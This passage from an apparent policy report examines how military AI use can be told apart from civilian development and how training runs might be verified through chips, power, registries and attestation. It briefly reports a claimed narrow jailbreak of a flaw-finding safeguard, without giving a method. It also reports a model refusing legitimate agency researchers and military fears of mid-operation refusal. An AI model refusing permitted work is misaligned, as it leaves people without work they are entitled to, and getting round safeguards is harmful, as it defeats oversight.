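The American government acted on that risk within days of the release, ordering Anthropic on 12 June to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, Anthropic understood that officials knew of a way around Fable 5's safeguard against finding software flaws. The company replied that it had received only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow,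 non-universal jailbreak", which in its view did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It switched off both models for everybody rather than try to sort its customers by nationality. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reported that a US official had confirmed the order, and described it as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

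Whether or not the jailbreak was serious, the order treated the public and restricted versions alike. This makes sense if the two differ only in their safeguards and officials no longer trusted those. But an order based on nationality doesn't distinguish civilian from military users. A hospital in Canada lost access along with any foreign army, and American agencies lost it only because Anthropic could not easily tell its customers apart by nationality.

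Under tiered access, the transition to military use therefore appears in the developer's customer records. A rival government might learn that Anthropic had trained a model with Mythos's abilities without knowing whether any armed force had the less restricted version. The developer would know which organisations had accounts, at least until it delivered a copy to a classified network.

### The Pentagon's contracts and the dispute over permitted uses

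American defence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, but the Pentagon's purchases from frontier companies became much larger in 2025. In July, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into work across the department. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements of the same size that summer. A foreign observer could learn from public information that these contracts existed and how much they were worth, but could learn little about what the models would do because the contracts' purposes were so broad.

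The details became public because the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over permitted uses. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He later gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree.

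Anthropic refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a designation that keeps a supplier out of sensitive military systems. He did this under two laws, and the courts have ruled differently on each. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the designation made under a law aimed at sabotage by an "adversary" and found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That law covers risks from "any person", and the majority did not think it required hostile intent, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

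Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can tell contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their work for the department, while the Californian court's injunction blocks the wider ban.

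The appeals court's reasoning suggests that civilian development can have lasting effects on a military model. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority still accepted that Anthropic's training of the model could constrain military operations. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the Pentagon feared a loss of life if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The Pentagon's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, apparently the CDC. This is weak evidence about combat, since the agency was using the commercial model and Anthropic dealt with the problem. But armed forces that share the worry have a reason to do their own post-training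 or build their own models. Military development would then separate from civilian development earlier, inside institutions that publish much less than Anthropic does.

An "any lawful use" clause also makes a contract less informative, because an observer who obtains it learns only who the customer is. By contrast, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon listed permitted and prohibited uses, and the argument over two items brought the list into public view. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports a related point from seventeen former officials, who argued in a brief supporting Anthropic that companies cannot keep their safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may get them blacklisted.

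### What China's purchases can show

China's policy of *military-civil fusion* aims to make civilian technology and companies also serve the armed forces. It has attracted the most attention of any such policy, but The Ploughshares Monitor points out that the United States announced its own dual-use strategy in 1995 and that most armed forces spend money adapting civilian technology. A Chinese company's participation in the policy is therefore weak evidence that a particular model is military.

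Procurement records give more specific evidence. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes some of its tenders and contract awards, and researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have reviewed thousands that concern AI. They found private companies and civilian universities among the suppliers, alongside state-owned arms groups. A notice can reveal which unit is buying, from whom, and roughly for what purpose. These notices are evidence of a use transition, and foreign analysts can collect them without anyone's cooperation.

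The procurement notices also have gaps. An army can leave out its most sensitive purchases, and can stop publishing once it realises that foreigners are reading. A notice for "intelligent decision support" may not name the model inside the product. Leading Chinese developers also publish the weights of many of their models, so a PLA laboratory, or any other army's, can download and fine-tune them without buying anything from the developer. A rise in contracts is fairly good evidence of growing military interest, but analysts can infer very little from an absence of contracts.

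### How European law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption covers private contractors as well as ministries. A company that offers a system for both military and civilian purposes must follow the Act, but armed forces can use that system without being bound by it. The Act also applies when someone uses a military system for civilian purposes, such as policing or humanitarian work.

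If a company sells one model to banks and to an army, the EU AI Act still requires it to report a large training run and assess the model's risks. This is because the Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems built on them, and its military exemption mentions only systems. The European Commission would therefore know about the development common to both uses, but it would have no right to learn from the army what data it had used for fine-tuning, how the model had performed in military tests, or what the model was connected to.

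The ordinary rules for modified models would not close this gap even if the exemption were removed. Under the Commission's guidelines, a customer who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A military project on the scale of K2-Horizon's supervised fine-tuning, which used about 2 per cent as much compute as pretraining, would use about a fifteenth of that limit.

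An army that builds a model only for itself is even less visible to the Commission, which has no civilian product to supervise. The exemption reflects the EU's limited powers over national security, and member states would probably not have accepted the Act without it. But because of the exemption, European supervision is strongest for models with many civilian customers and stops at the use transition.

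### Is there a useful dividing point before deployment?

Claude's history mostly supports the view that there is no useful point before deployment at which to divide military from civilian development. The commercial and government versions probably shared their most expensive steps. The later changes cost little, and several would also have suited civilian customers. With Fable and Mythos, only the safeguards had to change. If the user decides whether a system is military, as Hickey argues, there may be nothing military to find before deployment.

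Others would put more weight on the difficulty of turning a model into a weapon. Hickey rates hardware as highly distinguishable because its type, its tests and where armed forces station it all reveal something about its purpose. His example is the American Aegis missile defence system. According to Hickey, Vladimir Putin supported its deployment in the Black Sea in 2009 because it would not have been very effective against Russian missiles. A more general model might learn to predict the path of a longer-range missile, but the interceptor would still need different hardware to hit it.

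Inspectors have made finer distinctions than this. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they measured neutrons to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Help Net Security objects that AI gives inspectors no comparable signal, because a model's weights and code show no outward sign of how it will behave. This is a good objection to inspecting models but a weaker one to inspecting weapons, since an observer may be able to see that an army has tested a new drone without reading its software. The observer would still not know whether the drone was controlled by a frontier model, a simple program, or a human operator.

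The argument from hardware works best for drones, missiles and other physical weapons, where engineers have to fit the model into a machine and test it. It works badly for cyber attacks, intelligence analysis and planning, which need no special machine and are also the tasks that suit today's general-purpose models best. The public knows that American forces have used AI in the war with Iran partly because the military confirmed it, as Fox News reported in *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

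A treaty that banned turning a civilian model into a military one would be hard to verify before deployment. Inspectors might be able to look for field trials of an autonomous weapon. But for a model that attacks networks, the last step before use may be a new set of permissions, and the only evidence may be in records that both the developer and the agency want to keep secret.

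## Can large training runs be monitored through chips, power and data centres?

Training a frontier model requires buildings full of chips running for weeks or months, which is harder to hide than an army's prompts and permissions. Data and algorithms can be copied with little trace, but computing power comes from equipment that somebody has to manufacture, ship, house, power and cool, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls a large training run "a reasonably visible industrial event". The evidence appears before the model is ready to use, when there may still be time to respond.

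### The size of a frontier run

Suppose a developer wants to perform 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, a hundred times the European threshold. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, about that of an H100, and reaches 40 per cent of it, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip performs

0.4 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

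The run therefore needs about 290,000 chips. If each draws 1.4 kW, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, the site needs about 400 MW, roughly what 340,000 American homes use on average.

That is large but no longer exceptional. Epoch AI put the biggest operating AI data centre, xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 MW in September 2026. A site of that size, filled with the chips in the example, could finish the run in about six weeks.

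The developer can also use fewer chips and train for longer. Over 200 days, the same run needs 145,000 chips and 200 MW. An observer who knows only the size of a site can therefore work out the largest run it could complete by a given date, but not whether such a run is under way.

### Compute thresholds in law and in draft treaties

A compute threshold marks the stage of production at which a training run becomes large. Legislators use it as a stand-in for a capability threshold because a developer can calculate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. The table applies the assumptions above to several thresholds.

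| Training compute | Chips for a 100-day run | Power | Where the number appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 3 | 4 kW | MIRI's draft treaty: monitoring begins |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 | 40 kW | MIRI's draft treaty: limit on post-training |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.4 MW | MIRI's draft treaty: limit on any training run |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 4 MW | EU AI Act: extra duties for the developer |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 40 MW | US executive order of 2023: report to the government |
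| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 400 MW | The example above |

President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025, though California's SB-53 uses the same 10^26 figure. The order had also required owners to report any computing cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 of the chips in the example. That requirement would have been easier for an outsider to check, since it depended on the hardware in a building rather than how the owner had used it.

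The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit behind Scher and Thiergart's study of verification, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that is meant to stop anyone building superintelligent AI until it can be done safely. The draft's limits are therefore far lower than those in existing law. Pretraining the largest K2-Horizon model took roughly 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of the European threshold but twice what the draft would allow. Under the draft, states would also register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, the number in two ordinary AI servers.

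The threshold largely determines which monitoring methods can work. A 400 MW site needs its own substation, while a 0.4 MW site could occupy one floor of an office building and could not be found from photographs.

### What the methods can find

Scher and Thiergart warn that the vast majority of the mechanisms in their catalogue need years of research before anyone could use them. They still have some hope, because physical access can often replace the missing technology. For example, an inspector who can enter a data centre does not need a chip that reports its own location. The maturity ratings below are rough judgements.

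| Method | What it can find | What it misses | What it requires | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records and registries | How many chips each buyer received | Smuggled chips, older stock, chips from makers outside the system | Cooperation from makers and exporters | Partly in use, for export controls |
| Location verification | Whether a chip is roughly where its owner claims | Who is using the chip | Tamper-resistant chips and nearby servers | Early |
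| Satellite and thermal images | Construction, cooling equipment, heat | Small or disguised sites | Regular images and trained analysts | Good for large sites |
| Electricity data | Large, steady demand | Private generation, demand that resembles another industry | Local grid or company records | Good at home, poor abroad |
| Declarations | What the owner admits | Whatever the owner leaves out | A rule and a penalty | In use within some countries |
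| Inspections | Whether declared chips are present | Undeclared sites | Physical access | Technically ready, politically hard |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden sites, false records, plans | Projects with few or frightened staff | Safe channels and protection | Long used in other fields |

### Images, heat and electricity

Almost all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. Operators remove the heat with chillers, fans or cooling towers, which usually stand on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph them. If a site has 200 chillers that can each remove 2 MW of heat, its capacity is at most about 400 MW. Epoch AI uses this method, along with building permits and company statements, to estimate the size of large sites. Construction takes many months, so photographs of a new substation can give early warning that somebody is preparing for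 a large run.

Thermal images add evidence that the equipment is running, but they don't show what it is running, because a data centre used to answer questions for millions of customers can be as hot as one used to train a model. Measuring power use more closely might help, since different workloads use the chips differently, but Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult when a state is trying to mislead the observer.

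National electricity statistics are almost useless for detecting a large training run. The 10^27 run would consume about 970 gigawatt-hours in its 100 days, which is around a hundredth of one per cent of what China generates in a year. Local power records are more useful, especially when combined with import records. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If a company reports importing 10,000 chips, its site should need about 14 MW. If the site draws 20 MW, it may hold about 4,000 undeclared chips, although ordinary servers or less efficient cooling could also explain the difference. The discrepancy would give Malaysia reason to question the owner, which it has the authority to do.

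A rival state would not have Malaysia's records, and would have to search a large country for a data centre that may be hidden. Scher and Thiergart think governments should concentrate on tracking chips instead. They argue that hidden data centres may be hard to detect, and that advances in *distributed training*, in which separate sites work on one model, will let many small data centres act as one. Chips also pass through a supply chain with few companies to watch. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor data centres, but they consider this less reliable than tracking chips.

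### Counting chips

In a chip registry, the manufacturer records each chip's serial number and first buyer, later owners report every sale or move, and inspectors compare the register with the chips they find. Export controls already produce some of these records. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, lets American companies apply to sell certain advanced chips to China. It requires checks on the buyers and caps the volume at half of what the companies sell to American customers, which requires counting the chips.

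Inspectors would not have to see every chip. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and secretly moved 29,000 of them, enough for a 10^26 run in 100 days. An inspector picks entries from the register at random and asks to see each chip. The chance that *n* checks in a row find nothing missing is

(1 − 0.029)^n,

which falls to 5 per cent after 102 checks. About a hundred visits to the right racks would therefore give a 95 per cent chance of noticing that something was wrong.

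The calculation makes inspection look easier than it would be. If 1 per cent of the register's entries are wrong because chips have broken or are in transit, a hundred checks will find one such error on average, and the inspector must then work out whether it is an honest mistake or a sign of diversion. The inspector also has to reach any site in the country before its owner can bring chips back from somewhere else. And the method checks only declared chips, so it would miss any that were smuggled in or that a Chinese factory made for a Chinese customer outside the system.

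Scher and Thiergart consider physical inspection the only method of locating compute that governments could start using immediately. Inspectors would count the chips in each declared data centre and install security cameras to check that none were removed. Monitors at the few factories that make advanced chips could record new ones as they were produced. Both tasks are easier if most chips are in a few countries, because fewer governments have to consent. Export controls help keep chips concentrated in this way, so they could make an agreement with China easier to verify, even though China regards them as hostile.

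A treaty would also need to define an AI chip, as American export rules do now, so that inspectors would not have to track the processors in games consoles. A definition based on performance can go out of date as developers learn to get more from weaker chips.

### Checking where a chip is

Cameras and visits are expensive, and a chip could in principle report its own location. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret digital key and returns it, and the server measures how long this took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond. If the answer takes *t* milliseconds to come back, the signal had to travel both ways in that time, so the chip is at most

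100 × t kilometres away.

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 km of it at normal signal speeds, or within 750 km even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. It cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km from Singapore. Someone trying to cheat can add delay to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make a distant chip answer faster than the signal can travel. Slow networks make the test less precise. If a chip takes 30 milliseconds to reply even without deliberate delay, the server can only place it within 3,000 km, so the servers need to be reasonably close to the chips.

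Someone who extracted the key could put it in an ordinary computer near the server. That computer would answer on time while the chip worked elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the main security problem, and think the method probably needs chips that resist tampering better than today's. It would use either newly made chips or a second processor added beside existing ones. One advantage is that the owner would have to reveal only a general location and would not have to let anyone into the building.

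Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was developing optional software that would let data-centre operators monitor their chips, including their location. This can help an honest operator notice theft, but it does little about an operator who takes part in smuggling and leaves the software off. Governments would therefore have to make it compulsory, and then decide what to infer when a chip stops reporting, since most such chips will be broken, unplugged or disconnected from the internet for security reasons.

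Location verification also cannot identify a chip's user. The Singapore-based company Megaspeed is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China in breach of American export controls, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). It also supplies computing power to Chinese companies from chips in Southeast Asian data centres. A working location check might expose the diversion, but it would not reveal that Chinese companies were using the other chips, which it would correctly place in Malaysia.

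### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

Renting of this kind grew in response to American export controls. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the biggest importers of advanced chips after Washington restricted sales of the chips to China. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy them, but it appeared that they could rent time on them in a neighbouring country.

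In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that requires a licence to supply advanced chips to some overseas data centres. It applies to data centres that rent out a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in one of a list of countries that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The stated aim is to make it harder for these companies to train advanced models on American chips.

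"Significant" means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance* (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800,

and 12 million TPP is about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, gives a similar figure of 750. At 40 per cent utilisation, 760 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, or 9.5 × 10^24 in a year. By coincidence or design, a customer who rented exactly the permitted amount for a year would finish just short of the European threshold of 10^25.

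That amount of compute draws only about 1 MW, far too little to stand out in a satellite image. The rule depends on customer records instead. An exporter must find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone from a listed country owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't supply enough information, the law presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This gives data centres that want American chips a strong reason to keep good records and share them.

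The rule also covers some ways around the limit. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that sites sharing work as a single pool count together, even if their only link is digital. The control also applies to customers from other countries who train models for a Chinese company. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that a data centre needs authorisation when it starts renting American chips to a listed company above the limit, even long after the chips were sold, and that those already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. It's less clear how an exporter would discover that two unconnected data centres were serving the same customer.

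A second part of the rule is closer to a chip registry. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, because the Commerce Department sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports listing the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product, the quantity and the total processing performance. After a year or two, the US government should have a fairly detailed list of recent American-owned chips in these five countries, but not of chips that were already there.

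Lawyers doubt whether the Bureau has the authority for all this, and a court may have to decide. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau had previously advised that the export rules did not cover computing capacity provided as a service, since the provider ships nothing to the user, and had supported a bill to give it power over remote access. The Bureau now maintains that its earlier rules already covered a restricted company that was the main remote user of a data centre.

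In a change that has attracted less attention, the rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced, including its control on exporting the weights of advanced models. American rules now regulate chips and their rental more closely than before, while trained models are easier to export.

The rule is one-sided as a verification tool. The United States may learn a good deal from it about Chinese use of foreign data centres, but China learns nothing from it about American training runs, and it does not cover chips made and used inside China. Global Times (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule. Still, a treaty between the two countries would need something like it. Daley points out that any real agreement would depend on the other states that host chips and cloud services, and these are the states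 where the Bureau is now demanding records.

### Declarations and people who talk

Developers can make false declarations about their training runs, but a declaration gives inspectors a specific claim to check. Daley outlines an agreement in which the United States and China would each declare, in advance, any training run above an agreed size on chips covered by the agreement. Undeclared runs above that size would be illegal. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly run secretariat would compare these with chip inventories and request access if it found discrepancies.

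Monitoring large training runs through chips, power and data centres depends on comparing several independent sources. If a company declares 20,000 chips, but the manufacturer's records list 30,000 and the electricity supply would support 30,000, the company would need to explain the difference. A state that wanted to hide a run would have to falsify all three consistently, and it may not control the manufacturer. Inspecting the work of a known cluster without learning its owner's secrets is a separate and harder problem.

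Whistleblowers and interviews with staff can reveal things that meters cannot. Scher and Thiergart expect both methods to be effective, and point out that they have strong precedent and can test almost any claim, from the number of chips leaving a factory to the purpose of a model. A site with 290,000 chips needs builders, electricians, network engineers and researchers, and a government hiding one has to keep all of them quiet. Military projects are better at this than companies, because staff at a secret laboratory have usually passed security vetting, may face prison for talking, and may believe in the work. These methods probably work best when a state tries to divert a civilian company's chips, since many of the people who would notice never agreed to work on a secret programme.

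### When less compute is enough

The most serious objection to all of these methods is that the same result takes less compute over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that first took 10^27 FLOP would take about 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10^26 after two. Training it on the same chips in the same 100 days would therefore require about a third as many chips, and a third as much power, as the year before.

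| Years later | Training compute | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 290,000 | 400 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 96,000 | 135 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 11,000 | 15 MW |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 5 MW |

After two years, a run that would have filled almost half of the largest known site would fit in an unremarkable data centre. Better chips would let it fit in an even smaller one.

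The rate is uncertain. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language modelling had been halving about every eight months, or falling by a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Over two years, halving every 14 months gives 88,000 chips, and halving every 5 months gives 10,000. A negotiator setting a threshold today can't know within a factor of eight how many chips it will correspond to once the treaty has been in force for two years.

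One response is to lower the threshold on a schedule. This works for a while, but each reduction covers more universities and ordinary companies, and eventually the clusters are too small for inspectors to find. MIRI's draft treaty would address the cause by restricting research that makes training more efficient. That would require monitoring what researchers study and publish, which is much more intrusive than counting chips, and it would restrict research that also makes civilian AI cheaper. Governments seem unlikely to agree to this unless they were already very frightened.

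Another reply is that leading developers also benefit from better algorithms and usually spend the gains on still more capable models, so the largest runs would continue to show who was at the frontier. This is a good answer if a government mainly fears that its rival will pull ahead, but a poor one if it fears a particular ability, such as breaking into hardened networks unaided, because developing that ability takes less compute every year, regardless of who is at the frontier. Daley takes roughly this view, accepting training compute as a near-term warning sign but denying that it can be a permanent measure.

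Inference compute causes a different problem, because it can add ability without a training run. Each attempt at AISI's simulated network attacks could use up to 100 million tokens. For a model with 100 billion parameters, that is about

2 × 10^11 × 10^8 = 2 × 10^19 FLOP,

or 14 hours on one chip at 40 per cent utilisation. Text generation usually runs at much lower utilisation, so several days may be more realistic. In either case, no rule based on compute would notice one attack. Such rules might notice an operation that ran a hundred thousand attacks at once, since that needs many chips too. For this reason it makes sense to count a state's total stock of chips as well as its training runs.

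Reinforcement learning falls between training and inference. Much of the computing goes into generating attempts at a task, which separate machines can do while exchanging far less data than in pretraining. This makes the work easier to spread out and more like the ordinary serving of customers in appearance. MIRI's draft sets a separate, lower limit for post-training because post-training can add abilities. But 29 chips could reach that limit of 10^23 FLOP in 100 days, and K2-Horizon's final round of fine-tuning, at around 4.7 × 10^22 FLOP, would have stayed below it.

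In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, called the teacher. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of the teacher's output takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which 17 chips could perform in 100 days. The small model will seldom match the teacher in every area, though it may come close in a narrow field. The teacher must be trained first, so compute monitoring can still detect that earlier training run. After that, the teacher's developer's control over who may use it, and how much, matters more than monitoring chips.

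Distributed training mainly hinders monitoring that relies on finding large data centres. Spread over sites with 5,000 chips each, the 10^27 run would need 58 sites, each drawing about 7 MW and unlikely to stand out. Scher and Thiergart think a state breaking a ban would probably train this way, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. But the run would still need 290,000 chips in total, and a complete register would include them wherever they were. This strengthens the case for tracking chips. Distribution would help a developer evade a register only if combined with one of the other changes, and only if the run shrank enough that the missing chips could be mistaken for errors in the register.

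### Scale without purpose

Compute shows the scale of AI work but not its purpose. Daley observes that a single cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Monitoring can give good evidence that a production stage has begun, but it gives weaker evidence about capability and almost none about a use transition.

The November rule, for example, exempts compute that data centres supply only for "commercial recommender systems", the software that suggests products or videos, because the Commerce Department considers them less of a security threat. Nothing about the chips distinguishes this use from any other. To claim the exemption, somebody has to file a report stating what the chips are for, and officials then have to trust the report or find some way to check it.

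A rule that required notice of every large run would apply whatever the run's purpose, but it would miss an army that fine-tuned a civilian model. If the owner of a 400 MW site honestly declared a 10^27 FLOP run and then did a round of military fine-tuning on the scale of K2-Horizon's, the fine-tuning would add about 0.005 per cent to the total, far less than the 30 per cent error that European rules allow.

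## Can a state prove what its computers are doing without exposing its secrets?

Counting chips shows how much a site could compute, but to learn what it is computing, an inspector needs closer access to the models, data and code, which are among the most valuable secrets a company or a state has. A state wants to know whether its rival is keeping an agreement, but the access that would show this may also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. Daley takes this dilemma from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use it to explain why arms control is so rare. The dilemma is worst when nobody can monitor from outside, and when permitted and forbidden work share a building.

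Many AI clusters meet both conditions. An inspector checking whether a training run stayed below a limit might also learn how fast the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites support national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training. A good inspection method would give the inspector that answer and very little other information.

### The SS-20 and the SS-25

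Arms control has at least one good example of verification that protects secrets. Inspectors used neutron detectors to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25. The two shared a first stage, so an inspector looking at a closed SS-25 canister could not be sure what was inside. But the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one. Warheads give off neutrons, which pass through the canister wall, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one, so inspectors could identify the missile without opening the canister. The number of warheads was hard to disguise, and measuring it revealed little about how the Soviet Union built them.

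In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) agree with Help Net Security that AI has no equivalent signal. They want AI researchers to work on such problems with military leaders and arms control experts.

An inspector who obtained the weights could compute the file's *hash*, a short string that a standard formula derives from the contents. Changing one number in the file changes the hash completely, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. Matching hashes show that two files are the same, which helps in tracking a model but not in determining its purpose.

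The nearest equivalent to the neutron reading is probably an inspector's test of the owner's declaration that certain chips trained a certain model with certain data and code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into four checks: that declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that the declared clusters did nothing else, and that there are no undeclared clusters. A cheater needs a gap in only one of these checks, so the system is about as strong as the weakest of them.

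The study describes six "layers", each of which could in principle cover all four checks: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The last three need little new technology, and large projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 with work on Gemini. According to the study, a determined state will probably be able to get around the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress on them. The study covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for months, which excludes most military fine-tuning.

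### Re-running pieces of a training run

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check a declared training run:

1. While the model trains, software on the chips occasionally logs a snapshot of its weights. A hash of each snapshot prevents the developer from quietly replacing it later.
2. The developer keeps a record of the code, the settings and the order of the training data.
3. An inspector picks some pairs of consecutive snapshots at random.
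4. A secure computer starts from the earlier snapshot and repeats the training on the recorded data. If the record is honest, it should arrive very close to the later snapshot.

For example, a 10^27 FLOP run occupies 290,000 chips for 100 days, and hourly snapshots divide it into 2,400 segments. If the developer has falsified 5 per cent of them, 59 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one falsified segment, because 0.95^59 is about 0.05. Repeating those 59 hours of training takes about 2.5 per cent of the original compute, or 71 days on an inspection cluster of 10,000 chips.

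Taking a snapshot every minute would reduce the 71 days to little more than one, but the developer would then have 144,000 snapshots to store. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, these would take up 288 petabytes, compared with under 5 for hourly snapshots.

Honest re-runs can also give slightly different results, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. For example, if a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A training run contains an enormous number of such sums, and chips may do them in a different order each time. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small differences, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a developer might exploit this tolerance by skipping the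 training and inventing snapshots that pass the test. Inspectors need further tests to catch these fakes.

Rounding may be easier to control when a finished model answers questions. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, Cankaya (2026) argues that an inspector can reproduce an answer exactly if they know the weights, the type of chip, the software, how the chips shared the work and how many requests they processed together. He has demonstrated this on a small model. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper (*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*), a reader accepted the point but objected that training is harder because each step depends on the ones before it. Shavit's snapshots partly address this by letting the inspector start partway through training, but they do not solve the rounding problem.

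### Evidence from the chips themselves

In hardware attestation, the chip that runs a job also produces the evidence of what it ran. *Secure boot* lets the chip start only with approved system software. That software records which code, data and model each job used, and signs the record with a secret key inside the chip. An inspector can check the signature to confirm that the record came from that chip and hasn't been altered.

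A related feature, *Confidential Computing*, decrypts data only inside a protected part of the machine that is running an agreed program. A rival could use it to test a secret model and see only the result. Nvidia and other companies already sell versions of it, and AISI has piloted it for confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software.

Attestation could give the most complete picture of a chip's work, because other methods have to infer it from outside. But attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip, and chip security has a poor record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites the case of a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security module in 2020. It also estimates that replacing four million insecure H100s would cost $120 billion.

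Rivals would have trouble trusting even a chip with no known flaws. Cankaya describes an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon. They added no parts and didn't change the layout, so the sabotage was nearly impossible to find with an electron microscope. China would have to believe that no American agency had done this to an Nvidia chip, and the United States would have the same worry about a Huawei chip. Attestation will probably convince customers and domestic regulators long before it convinces either government.

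### Tapping the network

Cankaya's design tries to avoid the need for chips that both sides trust. It works roughly like this for a single request to a model:

1. The request reaches a group of chips through an optical cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A *tap* on the cable copies the traffic.
2. The tap sends hashes of the traffic to the inspector. The owner gets the same hashes, checks that they contain no hidden message, and stores the traffic itself.
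3. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The owner must supply the matching traffic to a sealed set of computers inside the data centre.
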